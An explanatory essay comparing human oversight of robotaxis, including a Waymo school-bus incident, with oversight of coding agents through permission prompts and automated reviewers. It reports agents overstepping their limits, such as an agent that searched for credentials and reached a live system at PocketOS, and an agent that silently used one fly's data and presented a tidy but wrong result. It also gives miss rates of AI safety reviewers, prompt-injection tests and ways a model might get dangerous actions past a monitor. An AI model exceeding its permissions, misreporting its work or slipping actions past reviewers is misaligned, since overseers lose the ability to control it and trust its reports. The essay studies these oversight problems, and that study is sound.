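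Robot companies are less exposed to this than they may seem. A remote assistant who judges whether a lane is blocked uses knowledge that regular drivers keep up outside work. Sharing requests among a pool of staff also helps. If each car needs help half as often and the company assigns each person twice as many cars, each person gets as much practice as before.

Practice sessions have to provide nearly all of an operator's experience with rarely used controls, such as Tesla's last-resort remote driving and Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder. Bainbridge recommended either simulators or a short period of manual control in each shift. The second option is impractical for a robotaxi company because staff would be practicing with passengers in the car.

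Developers are more vulnerable because a coding agent takes over the work that taught them to judge code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who use agents get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning claims, and newcomers may never develop the expertise needed to step in.

This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and present no new data. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that doesn't show that developers become worse at finding a dangerous command. They also rely on developers' own accounts of boredom and on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-authored. In those interviews, developers described feeling distant from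 code they had not written, which could make review harder at the time without any lasting loss of skill.

Following developers over time would provide better evidence. Researchers could test how well they find faults in unfamiliar code without help, repeat the test a year later, and compare heavy users of agents with people who still write most of their own code. If the heavy users got worse only when reviewing an agent's work, the likely problem would be inattention or too much trust. If they also got worse on the unaided test, they would probably have lost skill.

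Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Developers might also gain new skills from using agents, such as spotting the mistakes that models tend to make.

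Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop between tired overseers and the systems they approve. Developers often train agents on human approval. If overseers start to approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training could produce agents that write more confident, skimmable summaries, which would be even easier to approve without thought. They present this as a possible failure and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. But the testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so approvals could mislead a company that treated each one as evidence that the action was safe.

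Their remedies for skill loss include regular work without AI, refresher training and rotating people between assisted and unassisted tasks. These resemble Bainbridge's suggestion of manual control in every shift. For a developer, this might mean writing code unaided one day in ten. That would reduce output somewhat, but it would be far easier to arrange than letting a remote assistant practise on a car carrying passengers.

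## When the machine asks for help, is the human's answer any good?

Remote fallback works only if the human's reply is correct as well as timely. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo remote assistant in the United States gave a wrong answer about a school bus, and the car acted on it.

### A school bus in Austin

In March, the National Transportation Safety Board published *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central divider. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

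Three drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed, but nobody crashed.

The car had therefore stopped correctly without help, and the person's answer set it moving again. The answer was clearly wrong, but the preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant gave it. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the agency has not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so 2027 at the earliest.

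A second agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had been investigating the wider problem since October 2025. On November 9, 2026, it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency wants to know whether a software fix from late 2025 worked, since most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The query may show whether remote assistants contributed to other cases, but it has produced no findings yet.

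### A partial view and a narrow question

The NTSB does not describe what the assistant could see. Remote assistants generally depend on the car's cameras, and in Austin any vehicle in the lane beside the bus would have passed between the bus and the Waymo car. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so an active bus could look inactive in a still picture. If the assistant saw other drivers going past, that may have suggested the bus had finished loading.

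A better view would not guarantee a better decision. Five drivers had the bus right in front of them and passed it anyway.

The wording of the question may have mattered too. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have been an answer to either part. It didn't mention the stop arms or the children, so an assistant who took "signals" to mean only the lights could have answered without looking for anything else.

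The wording also meant that a "No" released the car. If the question had been "Has the bus pulled in its stop arms?", an assistant who could not see the arms clearly would probably have answered "No", and the car would have stayed where it was. When one mistake is much worse than the other, a company can word its questions so that a doubtful or careless answer leads to the safer result. An "I can't tell" button would help for the same reason.

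### When should the car accept the answer?

Suppose the car's software wrongly clears it to pass 10 percent of the buses that are loading children, and remote assistants wrongly clear it to pass 15 percent. If the car always follows the assistant's answer, it passes 15 percent of these buses, which is worse than the 10 percent it would pass without asking. If it passes only when both the software and the assistant clear it, and their mistakes are independent, the share falls to 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 percent.

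The drawback is more needless stops. Suppose cars send 10,000 requests, and 100 of them concern a bus that is really loading. In the other 9,900 cases, the software would needlessly hold the car back 5 percent of the time, and the assistant would do so 4 percent of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous cases that get through | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the software | 10 | 495 |
| Follow the assistant | 15 | 396 |
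| Move only if both agree | 1.5 | 871 |

Requiring agreement, rather than following the assistant, causes about 35 extra needless stops for each dangerous pass it prevents. This is worthwhile if each stop means waiting an extra minute behind a bus, but it would not be in a blackout, when stopped cars block ambulances.

Requiring agreement also keeps a car from moving until its software is confident, so the assistant can never help when the software cannot reach a judgement, which is often why the car requests help. A more useful rule would weigh the assistant's answer against what the software has already detected.

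With the same error rates, assistants would answer "No" for 15 percent of the buses that are loading and 96 percent of those that aren't. The table shows how a "No" should change the software's estimate.

| Chance that the bus is loading, before the answer | Chance after the assistant says "No" |
|---|---|
| 90% | 58% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.7% |

If the software had put the chance that the bus was loading at 90 percent, its estimate should have stayed above 50 percent after the human answered "No". Even a 14 percent chance is far too high when children may be crossing. Waymo's software can reject advice, but it didn't in Austin, and NTSB does not report the software's confidence before it requested help.

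### Two checks of the same picture

The 1.5 percent figure holds only if the software and the assistant make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely when both rely on the same cameras. If glare washes out the bus's lights or a lorry hides its stop arm, the software and the assistant will both tend to miss them.

Suppose assistants miss 60 percent of the loading buses that the software misses, and 10 percent of the rest. They still miss 15 percent overall, but 6 percent now get past both the software and the assistant, four times as many as before. If assistants miss every bus that the software misses, 10 percent get past both, so requiring the assistant's agreement adds no protection. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands found some overlap of this kind. The testers did especially badly on the commands that the automated reviewer had missed.

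A second assistant watching the same video would catch some mistakes caused by inattention, but would not see a stop arm that the camera never recorded. A separate source of evidence would be more valuable. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. Camera glare doesn't affect a bus's reported location, though a tracker can fail in other ways, such as by being out of date.

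### Failures that never reach a person

Unlike the car in Austin, the cars in Waymo's earlier school bus failures seem not to have asked for help. Waymo described these failures to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear the way.

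Waymo's account mentions no requests for remote help. That makes sense, because the software had identified continuing to drive as the right action and had no uncertainty to resolve, so even an excellent remote assistant would have made no difference.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had the fix by November 17. By then, police or school authorities had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo on November 24, cited a letter from Austin's school district that listed 19 incidents.

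The district could count the violations because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a robotaxi commit one. A city without cameras on its buses may therefore have fewer reports without having fewer violations.

An invented example shows how much it can matter when cars fail without asking for help. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 1,000 buses that are loading children. They wait correctly for 960, ask about 30 and illegally pass 10 without asking. If assistants get 15 percent of the 30 wrong, the cars will illegally pass about 4.5 more, for a total of 14.5. Perfect assistants would reduce the total only to 10, and a company that reviewed only its remote sessions would miss those 10.

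If the cars requested help whenever they were slightly unsure, staff would see some of those 10 cases, but not the ones in which the software is wrong with high confidence. Those require a fixed rule, such as requesting help at every stopped school bus. This would probably take little staff time. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week (Education Week, 2026). At 20 seconds each, 5,000 requests a week would take 28 hours, about a quarter of one percent of the weekly hours provided by 70 people on duty around the clock. However, the staff might develop approval fatigue, and the rule would not work if the car failed to recognise the bus.

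Waymo's response to the closed freeway lanes avoids that last problem. Rivers reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until it has a better remedy, so they don't have to detect closed lanes there, but it loses a valuable part of its service.

Otherwise, a company has to look for mistakes in trips where nobody asked for help. If one such trip in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. The company would need to check about 3,000 trips to raise that chance to 95 percent. Checking only the trips that involved a known danger, such as passing a school bus, takes far less work, but somebody has to think of the danger first.

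### The shortcuts developers take

People who oversee software agents face the same difficulties, although they have more control over what they check. A permission prompt can also frame the question badly. At PocketOS, a prompt would have shown the deletion command but not what was stored on the volume.

Dhanorkar and colleagues divide developers' oversight into four kinds of work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Of the 17 people they interviewed, 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day. Despite this experience, the interviewees relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the results.

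Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One read the plan, objected to anything he disliked, and didn't care what happened between the plan and the result. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, but the agent may not follow the plan. The plan also affects where the developer looks, much as the car's question affected where the assistant looked. If the agent deletes a file that the plan never mentioned, the developer has no reason to look for the deletion.

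Others relied on tests, and took passing results as proof that the code was correct. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over $100, and the agent misreads this as $100 or more. If the agent also writes the tests, it will probably repeat the misreading there, and the tests will pass even though the code wrongly discounts an order of exactly $100.

Several of the developers knew that this shortcut is only as good as the tests. One argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code entirely. That is reasonable for a small, well-defined program, because a test that a person has written or carefully checked provides evidence from outside the agent. But it is much harder to write tests for everything a program should *not* do, such as sending customers' data to the wrong place.

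Many people skimmed lists of functions, summaries of changes or diagrams they had asked the agent to draw. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it will usually miss a subtle error in a long calculation.

Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that they are right, especially if they run on different models. But if the prompt is ambiguous, both may misread it the same way, just as a poor camera picture may mislead both the software and the assistant.

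Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations to having too much to review, not as laziness. They are surely right that nobody can read everything. But they interviewed developers and did not measure how many faults each shortcut let through, so their study cannot show which shortcuts are safe enough to keep.

### One fly standing in for the group

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe similar problems in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing whether coding agents could do routine scientific analysis properly. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those averages across the group.

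The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the team's range for a correct answer. The researchersis discovered only by reviewing its steps that it had used data from one fly instead of the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

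Suppose five flies slow down by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 5. An agent that copies the third fly's result five times also reports an average of 5, but it makes the flies look identical when one slowed nine times as much as another. With different flies, the same method could also get the average wrong. The agent hadn't flagged any difficulty, so a team that waited for it to ask for help or checked only the final number would have accepted the work.

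Reading everything an agent does would catch more of these failures, but it takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two American cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them, and could probably look up the answer faster.

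Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. They think companies tend to provide a means to intervene, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, without the knowledge and visibility people need to use it well. The Austin case may fit this description, since the assistant could release the car with one word, but that depends on what was on the screen. The evidence for the argument is also narrower than it may seem, because Passi co-wrote the interview study of developers too, and the laboratory was evaluating agents, not relying on them for its research.

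Ryo had a quicker way to check another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the labelling started. This check takes seconds, and because it relies on knowledge of how flies walk, it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

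But the plot can look right when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the lines still alternate. If a leg switches between ground and air every ten frames, one label in ten will be wrong. To catch the error, somebody would have to compare a few labels with the video, especially around the frames where the leg lifts or lands.

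## What replaced human takeover, and does the replacement work?

The remote assistant in Austin answered a question wrongly but was never responsible for braking. Nobody could take over a driverless car in time, so robotaxi companies have largely stopped relying on people to prevent collisions.

According to the replies published with Interiano's letter, most companies' cars handle emergencies themselves, can reject advice, and seek a minimal risk condition if nobody answers or the connection fails. Motional's cars should do this even if the connection drops during a session. If staff cannot solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send a field worker.

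Giving up remote driving also improves security. Aurora's trucks have no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so neither an employee nor a hacker who broke into the system could drive one remotely.

For collisions, the replacement seems to work well. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error wouldn't erase it. Most of the improvement presumably comes from the onboard software. The figure also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as blocking a fire engine or illegally passing a school bus.

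### Remote driving at low speed

Tesla kept remote driving as a last resort. A remote operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla's software also limits acceleration and checks the car's condition before accepting a command.

A car at 10 mph has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph, so the cap makes crashes much milder. It doesn't necessarily make them rare. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which a remote operator was driving:

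| Date | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb |
| January 2026 | 9 mph | A barricade at a construction site |
| May 2026 | 2 mph | A hidden tree stump beside a dead-end road |

The two earlier crashes, both in Austin, happened even though a safety monitor was behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. No passengers were on board.

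Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because crash reports only cover crashes. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff drive cars remotely, so we can't tell from these three crashes how often remote driving ends in one.

Even a slow car can travel several metres before a remote driver can brake. Suppose the signal takes a quarter of a second each way and the operator needs one second to react. At 9 mph the car moves six metres before the brakes come on, which is enough to hit a fence while manoeuvring out of a tight spot. At 2 mph it moves 1.3 metres. Delay was probably not the main problem in Houston, because the operator could not have avoided a stump they couldn't see.

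Waymo's unused tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder is even more limited. It allows only short movements at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles.

### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is the lowest-risk state the car can reach in the circumstances, but the risk may still be high. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of what should happen after a car stops in this state, assumes that a car can choose the best manoeuvre available and still end up in an unacceptable position.

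Its main example is a car that stops in a motorway lane. An approaching driver who notices the car from 100 metres away has 3.4 seconds to brake or change lanes at 65 mph, compared with nearly nine seconds at 25 mph. A fault could also make the car swerve into the left lane as it stops, which would be even more dangerous.

A car that brakes without examining its surroundings may stop somewhere safe by luck. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that such a stop isn't a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the car didn't try to find the least dangerous option.

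*Automated vehicles* recommends that when a car has stopped in a traffic lane, a remote person should check whether it can reach the hard shoulder. This brings a person back in after the emergency manoeuvre, so they no longer have to react within a second. On a motorway they still need to act quickly, because each passing vehicle adds to the risk of a crash.

On city streets, a stopped car is less likely to cause a serious crash and more likely to be in somebody's way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analysed public records of such incidents, in which cars obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians. A car cannot always tell that an ambulance two streets away will soon need the lane. An emergency dispatcher may know, and so needs a quick way to reach somebody who can get the car moved.

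### Fewer cars when the staff are busy

Zoox can make fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are overloaded. As an invented example, suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. A fleet of 600 cars, each requesting help every 30 minutes, sends 20 requests a minute and keeps the staff busy half the time. If heavy rain makes each car request help every ten minutes, the total rises to 60 requests a minute. The company would have to withdraw 400 of the 600 cars to bring it back to 20.

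Those cars first have to finish their trips and park. If they leave the road at a steady rate over 20 minutes, the queue grows for the first ten minutes, peaks at roughly 100 cars, each waiting about two and a half minutes, and then clears. But if every car asked for help every five minutes, the queue would grow much faster than the fleet could shrink, and many of the withdrawn cars would get stuck on their way to park, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

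Reducing the fleet therefore works best if the company starts before the queue is long. Zoox has not disclosed how busy its staff must be before it reduces the fleet.

An employer could limit coding agents in the same way, by starting new ones only when reviewers have caught up. This would be easier than with cars, because an agent that hasn't started isn't in anyone's way. But the employer would give up some of the extra output it wanted from more agents.

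### From permission prompts to an automated reviewer

Coding agents are going through a similar change. Permission prompts rely on a person to stop dangerous commands, but most people in Anthropic's large experiment approved one. Anthropic and OpenAI now let software make most of these decisions.

The replacement starts by limiting what the agent can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project and run local commands but cannot use the internet or change files elsewhere. To do more, it has to ask, and an automated reviewer can answer in place of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer checks only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, so routine work inside the sandbox continues without review.

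*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With ordinary prompts, the user would have had to answer all 720.

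Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different way of sorting actions. The agent can read files, search, and edit files within the project without review. Project edits are allowed because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The reviewer judges most other actions in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged.

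The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving something dangerous. For example, the reviewer should block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login fails, which is how the trouble at PocketOS began.

Some prohibitions are fixed. For example, Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this must run the command personally or leave the automated mode. Like Tesla's 10 mph cap, this rule doesn't depend on anyone judging the situation correctly at the time, although the reviewer still has to recognise that a command would send private data out.

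When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Robotaxis work similarly, with software handling the immediate decision and a person stepping in when the machine gets stuck.

Anthropic made this mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

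### How often is the reviewer wrong?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its reviewer had wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The reviewer had also missed 9 of 52 real actions (17 percent) in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because that sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

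The quick check alone missed only about 7 percent of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower check prevented about 810 needless blocks in 10,000 actions but let more overreaching actions through.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the reviewer would needlessly block about 40 safe actions, stop eight dangerous ones and miss two. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, but a mistaken block does little harm if the agent quickly finds another way to do the job.

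In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in April by giving Claude Code tasks that left the permitted scope unclear. The reviewer missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the agent's changes never reached the reviewer, because they were edits within the project. Among the actions it examined, it missed 70 percent of those that went too far and blocked 32 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. But people often give vague instructions, so the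 result also matters in ordinary use.

That same month, Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3 percent of artificial examples of overreach. They warn that people can mislead the reviewer and that it doesn't guarantee security.

By August, Anthropic had strengthened its reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The share of Apollo's artificial attacks that got past the reviewer fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks while making the improvements, so the results on a separate set that Apollo kept hidden are better evidence of real progress. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The 7 percent is not comparable with the 17 percent miss rate from March, because the March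 test used real overreach and Apollo's used deliberate attacks.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a webpage or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with the reviewer on. Without it, 0.09 percent succeeded, or about two attacks if each model faced all 720. The models resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, so this test could show very little about what the reviewer adds.

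Commenting on Anthropic's results, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and doubted that any reviewer could stop an attack hidden in a software package the agent installs. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

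### Why 2.4 percent against 6.3 percent is weak evidence

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4 percent of flagged sessions with the automated reviewer and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval.

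Users chose how to work, so this was not a randomised comparison. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, the manual group will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. Cautious users might also differ from others in skill or in the tasks they give agents.

Looking only at flagged sessions creates another problem. In the invented example below, both methods have the same rate of serious harm, and the safety systems flag every harmful session.

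| | Manual approval | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged sessions | 190 | 500 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The automated reviewer could look much safer only because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in its group. Anthropic's account doesn't show that this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out. A better test would assign users to the two methods at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

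### Judging a command by what it does

Even a strict reviewer can miss harm that isn't visible in the text of a command. For example, developers often run a short command to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program. Instructions stored in the project determine what the command deletes, so the same command may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that deals with this by first running each command in a sandbox without internet access. Software records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and whether it tried to contact another computer. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay, and if it objects, the system restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

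The test used 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one of them the program the command ran would secretly destroy a file.

| What the reviewing model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
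| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model that saw only the conversation and the command prevented much of the harm, but it also blocked most of the safe tasks. When it could see what the command had done, it could tell harmful tasks from safe ones.

Claude Code's reviewer let harm through in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with their own reviewer inside Claude Code, the figure fell to 6.9 percent. Both reviewers used the same OpenAI model, so the extra information their reviewer had probably made most of the difference. The 62.7 percent therefore doesn't describe Claude Code as Anthropic ships it, and it comes from tasks that Wu and colleagues designed to hide the harm.

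Without a reviewer, agents caused harm in 19.7 percent of a broader set of 682 tasks. Five reviewers that judged only text reduced this to between 14.8 and 18.8 percent, and the new system reduced it to 6.7 percent.

Running a command in a sandbox first cannot help with effects that leave the sandbox, because nobody can take back a message that another computer has received. A program might also behave well during the trial and cause harm later. But the trial adds little delay, since the reviewer typically took about three seconds to decide, roughly as long as it did without the report.

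### Does an AI reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. This is a reasonable worry because companies often use closely related models for both jobs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the same model writes and reviews OpenAI's internal code.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI reviewers will become less independent of the systems they review, while people will rely on them more because the work is harder to check.

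Using a reviewer from another developer seems an obvious remedy, but it may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 models true and false statements and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. This depends on how often each model is wrong and on how strongly their mistakes are correlated:

*both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

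Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false statements that the first and second models accept. The correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. When their error rates are equal, it is 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The examples below use invented error rates, with correlations close to those in the study.

| Pair of models | First model's errors | Second model's errors | Correlation | Both wrong |
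|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Same family | 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, better second model | 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, choosing a more accurate reviewer helps more than choosing one from a different family, which helps a little. Gorbett and colleagues measured an even weaker benefit from mixing families. When they used one method to read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from the same family shared 9.8 percent of possible errors and mixed pairs shared 8.9 percent. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

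These were simple factual statements, not an agent's commands, so the exact numbers may not apply to agents. The study also measured honest mistakes, whereas a model with hidden aims might deliberately make a harmful request look routine. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer is not a defence against that.

A report of what a command did gives the reviewer evidence that the agent's account may leave out. If the agent wrongly predicts that a command will delete only temporary files, a reviewer that makes the same mistake will approve it. A file list showing that the source code is gone could correct them both. Showing the reviewer more evidence may therefore reduce shared mistakes more than switching to another company's model.

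### Fewer questions or better support?

Supporters of automated review argue that it lets people focus on the decisions that matter most. OpenAI wants its developers to move quickly on low-risk actions and higher-risk actions to be explicit. In OpenAI's illustration, a developer who answers three questions instead of 720 could spend several minutes on each. Those three are also far more likely to deserve a refusal.

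But the developer sees only the actions the reviewer has stopped. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, nobody asks the developer about it, just as nobody asked Waymo's staff about the buses its cars passed without requesting help. The developer also hasn't been following the agent's work, so they have to catch up before answering. Anthropic says its reviewer is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

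Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign agents around the person who oversees them. They think current tools present an agent's activity in a way that suits the agent, leaving users to make sense of it while also trying to get work done. They propose deliberate pauses at important moments and displays that help people regain situation awareness during and after a run. They have not tested whether these changes would help people catch dangerous actions more often.

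Anthropic's experiment, whose testers saw ordinary permission prompts, is strong evidence that such prompts work badly. It cannot settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how well people would do with better information. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the same model judged much better once it could see what a command had done. People might improve too, because "this deletes your source code" is easier to judge than the name of a script.

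Researchers could test whether developers catch more dangerous actions when they see a report of each command's effects instead of an ordinary prompt. They would give the reports to one group and the prompts to another, then plant dangerous actions that the automated reviewer misses. If developers with the reports caught many of them, keeping people involved would be worth the interruptions. If the reports didn't help, companies would do better to follow Willison's advice and restrict what agents can reach.

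People have one advantage over the reviewer because they know what they meant. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about the user's consent, so when an instruction is vague, the reviewer could send the user a plain question, such as "Do you also want to delete the copies your colleagues use?" The user could answer in seconds without reading any code.

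## Where does the comparison between robots and software agents fail?

Software agents are easier to stop than robots because they don't take up space on a road. They are often harder to keep track of, because anyone with an account can start more of them, while a factory has to build each robot. They are also often harder to judge, because most people can tell good driving from bad, but an agent's work may be too difficult for the person who has to check it.

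### Pausing, rehearsing and undoing

A robotaxi can block a road even in a minimal risk condition. A paused coding agent is only a saved record on a computer, so it can wait all weekend, and usually the worst result is late work.

Developers can also let an agent change a copy of a project and keep the changes only if they like the result. Robotaxi companies use simulators for a similar purpose, but a simulator can only approximate how a cyclist will react, whereas a copy of a program is exact. Developers can even restart an agent from the same point to find out whether it repeats a mistake, but nobody can return a real street to an earlier state to retest a robotaxi.

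Rehearsing an action in a test copy protects the live system only if the agent cannot reach that system. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test copy when it found a credential that gave it access to the live system.

Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. Programmers usually keep code in version-control software, which lets them restore any earlier version in seconds. But Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files, leaked information and unauthorised payments among the harms agents can cause, and people can repair some of these far more fully than others.

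| Action by an agent | Can somebody undo it? | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Yes, in seconds | Usually nothing |
| Deleting a database that has a backup | Yes, often within hours | A gap where the newest records were |
| Paying the wrong account | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Some or all of the loss |
| Emailing the wrong person | No, though an apology can follow | Whatever the recipient learned |
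| Leaking customers' data | No | New passwords help, but nobody can change a medical history |

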